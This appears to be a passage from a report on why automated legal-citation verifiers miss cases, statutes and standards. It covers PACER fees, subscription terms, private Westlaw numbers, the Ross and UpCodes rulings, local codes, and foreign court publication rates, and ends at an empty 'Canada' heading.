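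Older rulings are often on paper, and in some places newer ones are too. As of December 2024, 36 jurisdictions, counting territories and the District of Columbia, had a statewide electronic filing portal for their main trial courts, according to the National Center for State Courts. North Carolina's system had reached 49 of the state's 100 counties. Without electronic filing, someone has to scan a ruling before any database can include it, though electronic filing does not make the ruling public.

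Commercial docket services collect from the same local systems. DocketLayer's *state courts overview* describes a patchwork of software from competing suppliers, most of which can be reached only through each court's web portal and has no standard way for other programs to request data. Florida's records are spread across county clerks' portals, and New York runs its own systems, which DocketLayer considers notably difficult. As a vendor, DocketLayer has a commercial interest in stressing the difficulty, though the official surveys also describe rules that vary from state to state. A service that relies on a portal can collect only what the portal displays, which in Maryland would be the list of filings without the text of any ruling.

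### Which claims depend on trial rulings

Many legal claims can be verified without a trial ruling. The elements of fraud, the deadline for filing a lawsuit and the constitutional limits on a police search come from statutes and higher courts. Even if the verifier found a trial ruling on such a claim, it would be weak support, because it does not bind other courts or even other judges on the same court.

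When a lawyer makes a claim about local practice, such as that a certain judge usually postpones discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending, the only direct evidence is that judge's orders. Claims about discovery are generally difficult to check. Coleman notes in a review for Jotwell that district courts are often the only courts that regularly handle discovery disputes, since many never reach an appeal, and that judges seldom explain these rulings.

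Sentencing and evictions combine general rules with local habits. A statute sets the maximum sentence for an offense, but checking a claim about the usual sentence in a particular courthouse requires knowing what its judges do, and federal judges give their reasons aloud at the hearing. State law sets how much notice a landlord must give, but whether a county's judges will excuse a tenant who pays a few days late may be recorded only in individual case files.

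Damages raise a similar problem. Juries can award a sum without explaining it, and the cases that produce a written opinion are not a random sample. Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, propose a statistical correction for studies that estimate awards from court opinions. Such a correction may improve an estimate of the average award, but it cannot supply a missing ruling cited in a brief.

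Trial rulings can also matter for more general questions when the appeals courts have said little. In the ten years through 2016, the Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Florida, issued only eight precedential decisions in Social Security cases, by Martin's count. A lawyer looking for a case with similar facts would have to turn to rulings like *Ates*. Some trial rulings become influential without appearing in a printed reporter. *Almonte v. New York State Division of Parole*, a 2006 ruling by a federal trial judge in New York, had been cited 397 times when Martin checked. Judges may rely on such rulings more than lawyers expect. According to another Jotwell review, Gardner's article *Dangerous Citations* challenges the assumption that courts cite non-binding decisions sparingly.

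### How the visible rulings mislead

The effect of missing rulings on a verifier depends on the form of the claim. If a brief says that a judge once ruled a certain way, the verifier needs one document. If it cannot find that document, it can at least report the failed search.

A claim about a pattern is riskier, because the search returns results that are unrepresentative. Judge Porcelli sent the claim back to the agency in two of his six visible Social Security cases (33%), but in only eight of all 51 (16%). The report for another Tampa magistrate judge, Thomas Wilson, showed three opinions, two of them reversals. Adding the 27 rulings missing from the report lowers his reversal rate from two-thirds to just under half. Both judges looked more favorable to claimants than they were, while in McCuskey's study the visible cases understated how often judges sent cases back to state court. A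 verifier therefore cannot correct for missing cases with one standard adjustment.

More data from the same source would not necessarily make a sample more representative. Krent and Morris (2016) analyzed 10,743 Social Security decisions from Lexis to measure how much judges differed, and wrote that they had no reason to doubt that the sample was representative. Martin's Florida figures are a reason for doubt, because whether a decision reached Lexis depended partly on how carefully the judge's chambers applied a label.

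Negative claims are the hardest to check. Suppose a brief says that Judge Porcelli has never sent a disability case back because the agency ignored a psychologist's report. *Ates* would be the obvious counterexample, but a verifier searching the databases as they stood in 2017 would not have found it. The verifier would have found several of his other rulings, none of which contradicted the brief, and could easily have marked the claim as supported.

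## What do fees, licences and private citation numbers keep from a verifier?

Many of the rulings that a verifier fails to find exist as digital files. PACER charges for them by the page, and Westlaw and Lexis open theirs only to subscribers, with conditions on what software may do. A developer with enough money can pay the fees but must still meet those conditions. A free archive may hold a ruling without the number lawyers use to cite it, so a verifier can fail to match a citation to a text it already has.

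### What PACER charges for

PACER charges 10 cents a page for orders, briefs and docket sheets, up to $3 per document. The $3 limit does not apply to hearing transcripts or lists of search results. A search costs money even if it finds no matches, so a verifier pays to look up a fabricated case by party name. Looking up a case by its number is free, which helps with citations that give a docket number, like the one for *Jones v. Gelb*.

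Transcripts matter because judges give some rulings aloud. If the reasons take up three pages of a 200-page transcript, the buyer still pays $20.

PACER waives the fees of anyone who runs up $30 or less in a quarter, and 75% of users owe nothing in a given quarter, according to PACER's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Anyone can also read case information for free at a federal courthouse, and courts can exempt academic researchers and non-profit organisations that apply. Free Law Project's *Facts About PACER and CM/ECF* cites the program's director as saying that 1% of users supply 75% of the revenue. Free Law Project infers that these users are probably bots, but they could also be large law firms.

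Opinions are free on PACER only if the court has marked them as opinions. Free Law Project says that many documents lack the mark and that it knows of no way to get a refund after buying one. The fee therefore applies to many of the rulings that the legal databases missed, such as the *Ates* order on disability benefits and the First Circuit's "judgments".

The eight-page *Ates* order would cost 80 cents. A single ruling is cheap if the verifier knows which one it needs, but checking a claim about a judge's habits requires many. Because PACER offers no way to search the text of rulings, a verifier checking how Judge Porcelli decided the 51 disability cases that Martin counted might have to buy all 51 rulings, for up to $153.

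The page fee will rise to 12 cents for five years starting January 1, 2027, according to U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026). The quarterly waiver will increase to $40. The charge per document will still be capped at 30 pages, so the most expensive order will cost $3.60.

### Who should pay for the system?

The courts say they charge readers because Congress left them no other source of money. According to an archived edition of PACER's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the judiciary asked Congress in 1988 to fund electronic access to court records, and Congress told it to charge users instead. The fees now bring in about $147 million a year. The judiciary is also replacing its filing system, partly because of cybersecurity concerns, at an estimated cost of $700 million to $800 million over six years. Judge Robert Conrad, the director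 of the courts' administrative office, called the fee increase "a last resort".

Gabe Roth of the advocacy group Fix the Court called the fees price gouging. In the group's *Price Gouging Meets Chutzpah* (2026), he put the cost of pulling up a filing at a tiny fraction of a penny per page. That may well be right, but it does not answer the courts' argument, which is about the cost of the whole system, not of one more download. A better objection is that the courts would need this system even if the public read nothing. U.S. Courts itself describes it as the engine that runs the intake and processing of court records. It is hard to see why people who look up rulings should pay for so much of that.

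Three non-profit groups, the National Veterans Legal Services Program, the National Consumer Law Center and the Alliance for Justice, had already sued the government in April 2016 on behalf of PACER users over how the courts spent the fees. They argued that the law allowed the courts to recover only the cost of providing records. According to Courthouse News, the courts had also spent the fees on other projects, including audio systems and flat-screen televisions for jurors.

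In 2020 the Federal Circuit largely agreed with the groups. It ruled that the courts could use the fees to run the electronic records system but not for unrelated technology, as AIPLA's *Federal Circuit Affirms Limits on How Government Uses PACER Fees* (2020) explains. After nearly two years of negotiations, the parties settled for $125 million. A trial judge approved the settlement in March 2024, and more than $100 million of it will go back to users, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *PACER Opinion* (2024). One lawyer objected and appealed, but the Federal Circuit upheld the approval in March 2026, according to Mealey's *Federal Circuit Upholds Approval Of $125M PACER Class Settlement* (2026).

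The settlement refunds past fees but does not make future access cheaper. The 2020 ruling probably does not prevent the coming fee increase, since the courts plan to spend the money on the records system.

### The Open Courts Act

Only Congress is likely to end the fees. On June 2, 2026, Senators John Kennedy and Ron Wyden introduced a bill to replace PACER, the U.S. Senate's *Open Courts Act of 2026* (2026). It would help verifiers in several ways:

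- Access would be free for every docket, order, opinion and filing that is not sealed or otherwise restricted. It would no longer matter whether anyone had labeled a ruling as an opinion.
- The new system would have to offer bulk downloads and a programming interface, and it could not "unduly restrict automated tools" that access, index or archive the documents.
- Every order, opinion and decision would get a public citation made up of the year, an abbreviated court name and a serial number.

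The courts would have five years from the bill's enactment to deliver the system, or six if they told Congress that they needed more time. They could keep charging until then, and the bill calls for additional fees for bulk access and for private users who run up $25,000 or more in a quarter. A company that checks many citations could therefore pay more for several years before access became free.

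Afterwards, federal agencies would pay an annual sum equal to what they used to spend on PACER. If that fell short, the courts could raise filing fees on a sliding scale, and most people who earn less than $250,000 would be exempt. The cost would move from readers to the government and wealthier litigants. Supporters also expect savings, and Fix the Court's *Group letter on the Open Courts Act* (2026) cites Congressional Budget Office estimates of tens of millions of dollars a year.

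Earlier versions of the Open Courts Act came close to passing. Justia reported that the House of Representatives approved one in December 2020 and that Congress left a later one out of its large spending bill in December 2022. According to the digital rights group EFF, a previous proposal also had bipartisan support in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The 2026 bill went to the same committee, and its supporters asked for a vote there before the August recess. The official record, GovInfo's *Open Courts Act of 2026* (2026), shows only the version introduced in June.

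### What would it cost to buy every missing decision?

The data from Liu and colleagues give a rough upper bound on PACER fees. CourtListener's lookup failed for about one in ten of the distinct citations in their 245 appeals briefs, an average of 11.6 per brief. If PACER has all of these decisions, none is marked as a free opinion and each is at least 30 pages long, the verifier pays $3 for each decision. It may also have to open the docket sheet to find the right entry, which costs up to another $3 per decision and brings the maximum to about $70 per brief.

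Training examples are usually much shorter than briefs. The same study's test collection has 4,499 citations across 1,300 entries, or about 3.5 per entry. At the same failure rate, a million such entries would include about 353,000 citations that the lookup could not find.

| What the verifier checks | Unlocated citations | Cost of decisions | Cost with docket sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average brief | 11.6 | $35 | $70 |
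| One brief with 1,000 citations | 102 | $306 | $612 |
| One million short training examples | 353,000 | $1.06 million | $2.12 million |
| One million full briefs | 11.6 million | $35 million | $70 million |

The 2027 increase would add 20% to these figures. The actual cost would probably be far lower, because many rulings are short and a developer needs to buy each one only once. If the missing decisions were all as long as *Ates*, checking the average brief would cost about $9, and PACER would waive the fee for anyone who checked three or fewer briefs a quarter.

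The estimate leaves out searches by party name, which have no fee cap. It also assumes PACER has the decisions, but PACER does not cover state courts. A large AI company could easily afford one or two million dollars for the decisions PACER does have, but a university laboratory or a legal aid office could not.

Commercial databases can cost much more, up to $100 per query according to a law library cited by Liu and colleagues. At that price, searches would cost about $1,160 for the average brief and about $35 million for the million training examples. Subscribers on a flat rate would pay less per search.

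Some federal documents are free in CourtListener's RECAP Archive because another PACER user has already paid for them. UNC Law Library's *PACER Alternatives and Cost Cutting Strategies in Anticipation of Fee Increases* (2026) recommends the archive but notes that it contains only what users have gathered. A verifier will therefore find filings from a famous lawsuit there more easily than filings from a prisoner's appeal that only the parties opened.

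### What a subscription allows

Judicial opinions are not subject to copyright, so anyone who has the text may copy it. But Westlaw and Lexis subscribers receive the text under a contract, which can forbid bulk downloads, automated queries or the use of results to train a model, even if copyright law would allow all three. A lawyer may therefore have permission to look up a case on Westlaw but not to connect her own software to the service.

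Liu and colleagues used Westlaw to check their data, but the AI agents they tested had only CourtListener and the open web. They write that better automated verification will require either wider public access or systems built on top of the commercial platforms.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis already sell AI assistants, called CoCounsel and Protégé respectively. In 2025, LexisNexis also announced an alliance with the legal AI company Harvey that gives Harvey's users access to its case law. These products suit a law firm checking a brief before filing it, but an AI developer who wants to use millions of a verifier's verdicts as training rewards would probably need a separate agreement. Free databases can also limit automated access, as Canada's CanLII does.

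### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*

The leading case on the use of Westlaw material in AI concerns headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors write for each opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw. Its search engine took plain-language questions and returned relevant passages from about 10 million opinions, without generating text of its own.

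To train the system, ROSS hired the company LegalEase to prepare about 25,000 memos. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* describes each memo as containing a legal question and passages from opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. LegalEase used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. ROSS never showed the headnotes to its users, but Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 for copyright infringement and interfering with a contract.

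On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for Thomson Reuters on copyright. It was the first federal appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted material was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission.

The judges first had to decide whether headnotes are original enough to be copyrighted. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* explains that the threshold is extremely low, and that the editors met it by choosing which legal principles to summarize and how to word them. ROSS warned that protecting headnotes would give Thomson Reuters a monopoly over the law. The court disagreed because the opinions remained available to everyone and the same legal principle can be expressed in many ways.

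ROSS argued that its copying was fair use because it had copied the headnotes only to build a tool. The court replied that the tool did the same job as Westlaw and that ROSS meant it to replace Westlaw. ROSS could have worked from the opinions but chose the headnotes because they were easier to use. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote, as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. The copying also threatened Westlaw's business and a growing market in which publishers license headnotes as training data. Only one of the four fair use factors favored ROSS, because headnotes are mostly factual.

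The ruling matters for anyone training a verifier, because ROSS's memos closely resemble the training data a verifier would need. To judge whether a case supports a proposition, a model has to learn from many propositions matched with passages from opinions. Headnotes are ready-made propositions, but a company that copies them to build a rival to Westlaw now takes a serious legal risk. A tool with a different purpose might face less risk, since the court accepted that copying whole works to build a search tool can be fair if the tool serves a different function from the original.

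The court's answer to the monopoly argument is right about copyright but too optimistic about access. Anyone may copy a PACER opinion that lacks the right label, but someone has to buy it first. Copyright law also allows copying of decisions that a lawyer can open only in Westlaw, though in practice people can't copy them freely.

The case returns to the trial court in Delaware for the remaining issues and damages. The appeals court distinguished ROSS's search engine from AI that generates new text, so the ruling does not decide whether training a language model on copyrighted works is fair use.

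### Numbers that only the publisher can look up

Lawyers usually cite an unpublished decision by a number that Westlaw or Lexis assigned to it. In "2019 WL 1396975", WL stands for Westlaw and 1396975 is a serial number in its database. A Lexis number also indicates the group of courts, such as the federal appeals courts in "2007 U.S. App. LEXIS 256".

Courts do not issue private citation numbers or print them on their own PDFs, so an archive that collects the PDFs can hold a decision and still be unable to match it to its number. To do that, the archive needs a record of which number belongs to which case, and the publisher owns the complete list. The other details in the citation can identify the decision instead, but only if the writer included them and the verifier uses them.

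Private citation numbers also make false citations harder to expose. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 2025 case in the federal trial court in Philadelphia, the plaintiff's lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* as a March 27, 2019 decision of Pennsylvania's Superior Court. The citation gave a docket number (1712 EDA 2018), a Westlaw number (2019 WL 1396975) and a pincite (\*3).

The citation looks ordinary, but according to Liu and colleagues, its WL number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in northern New York decided a day later. Anyone with a Westlaw subscription could find the mismatch in seconds. A verifier without one would get a 404 if its database lacked the WL number, as it would for many correct citations. Even if the database held *Dolberry*, it would not link the case to the number in the brief.

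The wrong number could be a lawyer's typing error, so it does not prove that there was no *Tinch* decision. Liu and colleagues' system found more than ten citation errors that people had made in the original briefs, all filed before 2022. The docket number is a better test for *Tinch*, which anyone can check with the Pennsylvania court.

### Page numbers

The "\*3" in the *Tinch* citation is also a private number. It refers to a page in Westlaw's version of the decision, which may not match page 3 of the court's PDF. Public copies of printed cases often lack the publisher's page breaks.

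This helps explain why AI systems so often miss wrong page numbers. GPT-5 caught the most errors of any model in Liu and colleagues' tests, but it detected only 52.8% of the wrong pincites, compared with 95.2% of the altered quotations.

Copyright may be less of an obstacle for page numbers than for headnotes. In *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998), the Second Circuit held that a competitor could mark West's page breaks in its own copies of opinions. The Eighth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in *West v. Mead Data Central* (1986). Even under *Matthew Bender*, someone still has to obtain the books and record where each page begins.

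Courts can avoid relying on private citation numbers by issuing their own. More than a dozen states now use these "neutral citations", according to Free Law Project, which campaigns for more courts to adopt them. The Open Courts Act would extend them to the federal courts. A verifier could then look up new rulings by a number that appears in every copy, but it would still need the private numbers to check older briefs.

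### What CourtListener can check

CourtListener's lookup service is the main free alternative to the publishers' own indexes. It began in April 2024 with nearly ten million citations, as Michael Lissner announced for Free Law Project in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*. By May 2026, it had 18,119,492. That total is not a count of decisions, since one decision can have several citations, but each added citation can let a verifier find a case that the archive already held and could not match to that citation.

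Free Law Project says the software behind the service recognizes every reporter abbreviation in American case law. It also corrects common variations, such as "US" for "U.S.", before it searches. It does not look up statutes, law journal articles, or citations that lack a volume or page number, such as the one for *Jones v. Gelb*.

The service also limits how fast anyone can use it. It accepts up to 64,000 characters at a time, or about 50 pages, and looks up no more than 250 citations per request and 60 per minute. A brief with 1,000 citations would take about 17 minutes. The million training examples in the estimate above contain about 3.5 million citations, which would take a single account 40 days. Free Law Project offers bulk data and copies of its database to organisations that need more.

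In 2026, Free Law Project also connected CourtListener to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Eri O'Diah describes the connection in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener's Full Functionality*. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models use outside databases and tools. A user can ask Claude to check every citation in a brief, and Claude can search the opinions, read dockets and filings in the RECAP Archive, and find which later cases cite a decision. The connection is free with a CourtListener account.

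Claude's connection to CourtListener can help it get past some failed lookups. If a WL number produces no match, Claude can search for the party names, or open the docket and look for a ruling on the right date. Free Law Project says that an answer based on CourtListener data is categorically different from one that relies on the model alone. That is fair for cases in the archive, but the connection does not add missing cases.

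Claude also has to use the tools correctly. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a similar connection to CourtListener, and 21.5% of its calls to the database were invalid because it guessed how the tools worked from its training data without first looking up which ones were available. An invalid call doesn't show whether the cited case exists, so a verifier should correct and retry it before reaching a verdict.

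CourtListener does not yet have a citator, a tool that shows whether a case is still good law. Free Law Project is building one and plans to connect it to Claude. Until then, Claude can look through the later decisions that cite a case, but it will miss a reversal if the higher court's ruling is not in the archive.

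## Are statutes, regulations and technical codes easier to find than cases?

Federal statutes and regulations are much easier to find than cases. The government publishes the current text for free, software can download it in bulk, and everyone cites it by the same title and section numbers. A verifier can therefore look up a citation on the official sites.

State law is less convenient, and city and county law is scattered across private websites. The hardest rules to get are in technical standards that private organisations write and sell and governments then make binding. Even if the current version of a text is free, a verifier may need the version that applied several years ago.

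### Federal statutes and regulations

The United States Code arranges Congress's general laws by subject. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel offers free yearly versions from 1994 to 2024 on its page *Download XHTML Version of the United States Code*. According to the library news site infoDOCKET, Congress has formally enacted 27 of the Code's 53 titles, which makes their text legal evidence of the law. In the other titles, if the Code's wording differs from the original act, the act prevails.

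Federal agencies announce new rules in the *Federal Register*, which appears every working day. The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) collects the rules in force. The printed edition is official, and the government revises it a quarter at a time, on the first day of January, April, July and October, according to a Federal Depository Library Program training session. The free web version, the eCFR, is generally current within two business days, according to its *Reader Aids*. The eCFR should be accurate enough for nearly any claim, although it is not an official legal edition.

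A verifier can still fail to open a regulation that is free online. eCFR's *Request Access* notice says that, because of aggressive scraping, automated visitors may use only the site's programming interface. A language model that tries to open the ordinary web page may get this notice and a test designed to keep bots out. The verifier might then treat the regulation as missing when it only failed to load the page. The developer can avoid this problem by using the interface, which is free and needs no access key, according to eCFR's *Developer Resources*.

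### State statutes and regulations

Sarah Glassmeyer visited the official legal websites of all fifty states between September and December 2015 for the *State Legal Information Census*, published by LLRX. Every state had its current statutes online for free. Only Massachusetts charged for its regulations, at $110 for database access, but its court system posted a free copy.

Most of these online texts were unofficial, including 46 of the 51 statutory codes and 30 of the 50 collections of regulations that Glassmeyer checked. The limits on automated use were a bigger problem for a verifier. Only four of the code websites and three of the regulation websites allowed bulk downloads. Colorado prohibited robots and data mining on its regulations website. California's regulations were on a Thomson Reuters site whose terms prohibited copying or storing any part of it without the company's consent.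 The official edition was not an alternative for a verifier, because it is a printed looseleaf from the same publisher, according to the American Association of Law Libraries (AALL).

A verifier could therefore look up California rules one at a time, but building a searchable index of them would break the terms. Some states may have relaxed such restrictions since 2015.

Paid databases are not always more current than free sources. In 2020, Craig, a reference librarian at Samford University in Alabama, found that both Lexis and Westlaw had older versions of the state's regulations than the state's free website did.

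### *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*

Many states publish their statutes with annotations, which are notes under each section that summarize court decisions and list other material about that section. Georgia's only official code is annotated. A state commission hired Lexis to draft the annotations and claimed the copyright in them. Lexis received the exclusive right to sell the annotated code and in return agreed to limit its price and put the statutes without annotations online for free. The printed set cost $412.

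Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that republishes legal materials, posted Georgia's whole annotated code without permission. The commission sued over the annotations but did not claim to own the statutes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Georgia by five votes to four in *Georgia et al. v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2020).

Under a rule dating from the nineteenth century, judges cannot hold copyright in anything they write as judges, whether or not it is binding. The majority applied the same rule to legislators. It found that the commission was acting as part of the legislature when it produced the annotations, because most of its members were legislators and the legislature funded and staffed it and approved the annotations every year. Nobody could therefore hold copyright in the annotations, even though they did not have the force of law.

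Georgia warned that states would no longer be able to persuade companies to produce affordable annotated codes. Chief Justice Roberts answered that this was a matter for Congress. He also explained why annotations matter to ordinary readers. Someone using the free, unannotated "economy-class" code would find laws that charged political candidates hefty fees, with no exception for the poor, and criminalized broad categories of consensual sex, but would not learn that the Georgia Supreme Court had held important parts of those laws unconstitutional.

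If a brief states that an unenforceable statute applies, a verifier can find the section, match the wording and mark the false claim as supported. To check whether a statute is enforceable, the verifier also has to search for decisions that interpret it or strike it down, so gaps in access to case law limit its checks on statutes too.

Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that 25 other jurisdictions had arrangements like Georgia's. The ruling could therefore free a lot of material from copyright, but it does not cover annotations that a publisher writes independently or require anyone to hand over a copy. Public.Resource.Org later used Tennessee's public records law to seek that state's code from a division of LexisNexis. The Tennessee Chancery Court, a trial court, dismissed the petition in its *Memorandum and Final Order*. According to AALL's *Tennessee* page, the state's free code is on a publisher's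 website, where readers must accept terms and conditions before opening it.

### Agency decisions and guidance

Government agencies also decide individual disputes, for example over taxes, driving licenses and compensation for injured workers. These decisions can show how an agency applies an unclear rule.

Lemyre, in *State Administrative Decisions Census*, looked for administrative decisions on 96 state websites in September 2016. Sixteen states appeared to have none online. He scored each state out of eight for features such as archives, search and freedom to reuse the text, and the average was 2.45. Glassmeyer's average for state court decisions, on the same scale, was 4.8. Some agencies referred readers to Westlaw or Lexis.

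Lemyre discloses that he is a founder of Lexum, a company that sells software for publishing decisions. His count is also rough, because he checked only three agencies in each state that had no central office for these disputes. Other agencies in the sixteen states may have posted decisions he did not see. His explanation for the gap is still plausible. These decisions often contain personal details that someone has to remove first, which costs money and causes delays.

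Agency guidance, such as a manual or a letter explaining how an agency interprets a rule, is generally not in the Code of Federal Regulations. A verifier usually has to search each agency's website. Nobody seems to have measured how much guidance is missing. Guidance is often not binding, so it is better evidence of an agency's position than of what the law requires.

### City and county codes

Local law governs zoning, building permits, noise and many other everyday matters. Most of it is public, but no central registry shows where each city or county keeps its code. Many local governments publish their codes on commercial platforms designed for people to read in a browser. The largest is Municode, according to *Zoning in American Cities* (2025), which needed custom software to collect zoning rules for 2,723 places from the site. Some cities put zoning rules in a chapter called "Zoning",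 while others put them under headings such as "Streets, Sidewalks, and Public Property", so a verifier can miss a rule even when it has the right city's code.

*Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measure of how much local law is available. The researchers gathered the codes of 9,239 cities and counties, which they describe as nearly all those publicly available. Two well-known legal AI resources, the Pile of Law text collection and the LegalBench test, do not include local ordinances.

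The public version of LOCUS is much smaller, with one code for each of 2,309 counties, or 73% of the 3,144 in the United States. If both the county and its largest city have a code, the public version includes whichever is longer. Peskoff and colleagues say that the covered counties represent 94% of the population, but many of those people live in a smaller city or outside the city whose code is included. The other 7,000 or so codes will be available only to researchers who sign an agreement. No comparable coverage figure seems to exist for open collections of state statutes and regulations.

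Converting the pages to text cost only about 30 cents per thousand, which comes to roughly $2,100 for all seven million. Getting the files was harder because the platforms had anti-bot measures and 15-second delays between requests, and some could not assemble very large PDFs.

After finding a relevant document, the verifier must still work out whether it applies. A city ordinance may conflict with a county rule, and a state statute may override both. LOCUS does not resolve such conflicts, so finding a matching sentence in a county code does not show that the rule governs a particular house.

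### When the rule is in a privately sold standard

Governments often make a technical standard binding by naming it in a law without reprinting it. This practice, called incorporation by reference, saves officials from writing their own rules on, say, the strength of steel, but readers may have to pay to see the standard even when the law that names it is free.

Philadelphia's building law, for example, adopts the 2018 edition of the International Building Code, a copyrighted work by a private organisation called the International Code Council. That code incorporates standards from ASTM International, a non-profit that writes technical standards for many industries and sells them singly or by subscription.

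Suppose a contractor claims that Philadelphia requires a building material to pass a test at a certain temperature. The verifier can find the city's law, follow it to the building code and see that the code requires testing under a named ASTM standard. If the temperature appears only in the standard, the verifier can confirm that a test is required but should answer "cannot tell" on the temperature.

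Buying the standard from ASTM might not settle the claim. A recent lawsuit concerned ten standards incorporated in the 2018 code, and ASTM has since updated nine of them, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). A newer edition does not become binding just because ASTM publishes it. If the new edition changed the temperature, a verifier that used it would reject a true claim.

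UpCodes, the start-up sued in that lawsuit, is a better source. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* describes how it posts the editions that governments have adopted, with any local amendments, and arranges them by jurisdiction. Anyone with a free account can read them. Standards organisations can also let people view a standard on screen without downloading it. A contractor can check a temperature that way, but a verifier may be unable to search or store the text, so a person might have to look it up and record the answer.

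### Can anyone copy a binding standard?

ASTM has sued two organisations that posted its standards. The first, Public.Resource.Org, won in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in 2023 (Mealey's, *3rd Circuit*, 2026). The court held that posting standards incorporated into law was fair use when done non-commercially (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*).

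UpCodes was a harder case because it is a business that sells extra features, including AI tools. On April 7, 2026, the Third Circuit still refused to order it to take the standards down while the lawsuit continued. The judges thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use. UpCodes posts the standards to show people what the law requires, which differs from ASTM's purpose of promoting good industry practice. UpCodes copied entire standards, but the building code had incorporated all of their text. Even the parts labeled non-mandatory could help a reader understand the mandatory ones.

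The same court ruled against ROSS over Westlaw's headnotes less than six months later. The two rulings are consistent because ROSS could have worked from the judges' opinions, while UpCodes could not show people the law without copying the standards. A developer who copied standards adopted into law to check claims about building law would have an argument similar to UpCodes's, though neither case concerned an AI verifier.

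ASTM's strongest argument is that it pays for its work by selling standards. If free copies cut its income, it may write or update fewer of them, and public safety could suffer. The Third Circuit accepted that this could happen but found little evidence of how much ASTM stood to lose. ASTM had not shown what share of its revenue came from standards incorporated into law, or whether free copies of old editions reduced sales of new ones.

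That reply is good for the nine standards that ASTM has since updated, because engineers who want to follow current practice still have a reason to buy the current editions. It is weaker when a government adopts the latest edition, because the free copy is then a full substitute. The court treated the market evidence as inconclusive, and a fuller record could change the result.

Congress may settle the question first with the Pro Codes Act, which would let a standards organisation keep its copyright in a standard incorporated into law if it displayed the text online for free. This would help people who want to read a rule, but it could hurt automated verifiers. A standards organisation could meet the condition with a page that software isn't allowed to copy, and the Act would give it a stronger basis for suing anyone who copied it.

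The House bill was introduced on June 23, 2025, and went to the Judiciary Committee, according to The Lobby's *Pro Codes Act* (2025). Jonathan Band testified about it there on April 21, 2026, as recorded in the Library Copyright Alliance's *Pro Codes Testimony* (2026). Senators introduced a Senate version on March 19, 2026, and PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026) still listed that version as in committee at the start of September.

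### Finding the text for the right date

A claim about a statute or regulation can be true of an earlier version but false of the one online today. For example, agencies regularly raise civil penalties for inflation. If a 2010 brief correctly states that year's maximum fine, a verifier that checks it against today's regulation will find a higher figure and could mark the claim as false.

The verifier has to work out which date a claim refers to before it chooses a version of the law, because that date may differ from the date of the brief. If the brief concerns an accident in 2008, for example, the safety rules of 2008 may decide the case.

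Free sources vary in how far back they go. The state figures come from Glassmeyer's survey in 2015:

| Text | Earlier versions available free online |
|---|---|
| U.S. Code | Yearly downloads from 1994, plus scans of older editions at the Library of Congress |
| Code of Federal Regulations | Yearly editions from 1996; any date since January 2017 on the eCFR |
| State statutes | Median starting year 1994; no archive in 15 states |
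| State regulations | Median starting year 2000 |

For a federal regulation in force on a day since January 2017, the verifier can get the text as it stood then from the eCFR. Earlier dates take more work. For a claim about March 2010, if the relevant part of the CFR is revised each July, the verifier has to start with the edition of July 1, 2009, and then check the *Federal Register* for changes over the next eight months. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's copy of the official instructions, readers must use the two publications together and can find the sections that have changed in a monthly list.

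State archives are often harder to use. Most of those Glassmeyer found held the separate acts the legislature passed each year, or the registers in which agencies announced new rules, rather than old editions of the code. To recover an old text from these, the verifier has to find every relevant amendment and apply or undo each one in order. If it misses one, it may produce a version that was never in force.

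Subscription services can make past regulations easier to find. For example, UCLA Law Library's *State Regulations and Administrative Law Registers* guide directs readers to Westlaw for Alabama's past regulations from 2002 onward. A verifier without a subscription could find Alabama's current rule on the state's free website but still be unable to check what the rule required in 2005.

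## How does access to court decisions differ outside the United States?

Free websites hold most Canadian court decisions and about four in five of the judgments that the senior courts of England and Wales might be expected to publish. German state courts publish only a few percent of their decisions. China put more than 140 million decisions online, then removed some and posted far fewer new ones.

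The main obstacle to access also differs by country. American decisions are often behind a fee or a subscription. When a German decision is unavailable, it is usually because a judge chose not to publish it, so a paid database may lack it as well. Canadian decisions are free to read, but the main website does not let AI agents read them.

| | Canada | England and Wales | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
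| Main free source | CanLII, a non-profit | Find Case Law, run by the National Archives | Separate state and federal databases | China Judgements Online, run by the Supreme People's Court |
| Share published | Most court opinions; no measured rate | Just under 80% of listed senior-court judgments | 1.5% to 5.6%, depending on the state (2023–24) | 41% of civil, 56% of administrative and 67% of criminal trial-court cases (2014–17) |
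| Weakest coverage | Older decisions | Crown, County and Magistrates' Courts | Lower courts | Family cases and recent suits against the government |
| Starting date | Mainly from about 2001 | 2001 | Varies | Mainly from 2014 |
| Language and format | English and French web pages | English, in structured text | German, in varying formats | Chinese web pages |
| Automated use | Closed to AI agents | Bulk analysis needs a free licence | Rules vary | Registration, caps on results and blocks on scraping |

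These percentages are not directly comparable. The English figure excludes the courts that hear most ordinary cases, and the German figure excludes the local courts. The Chinese figures cover all first-instance cases (those before the first court to hear them).

### Canada

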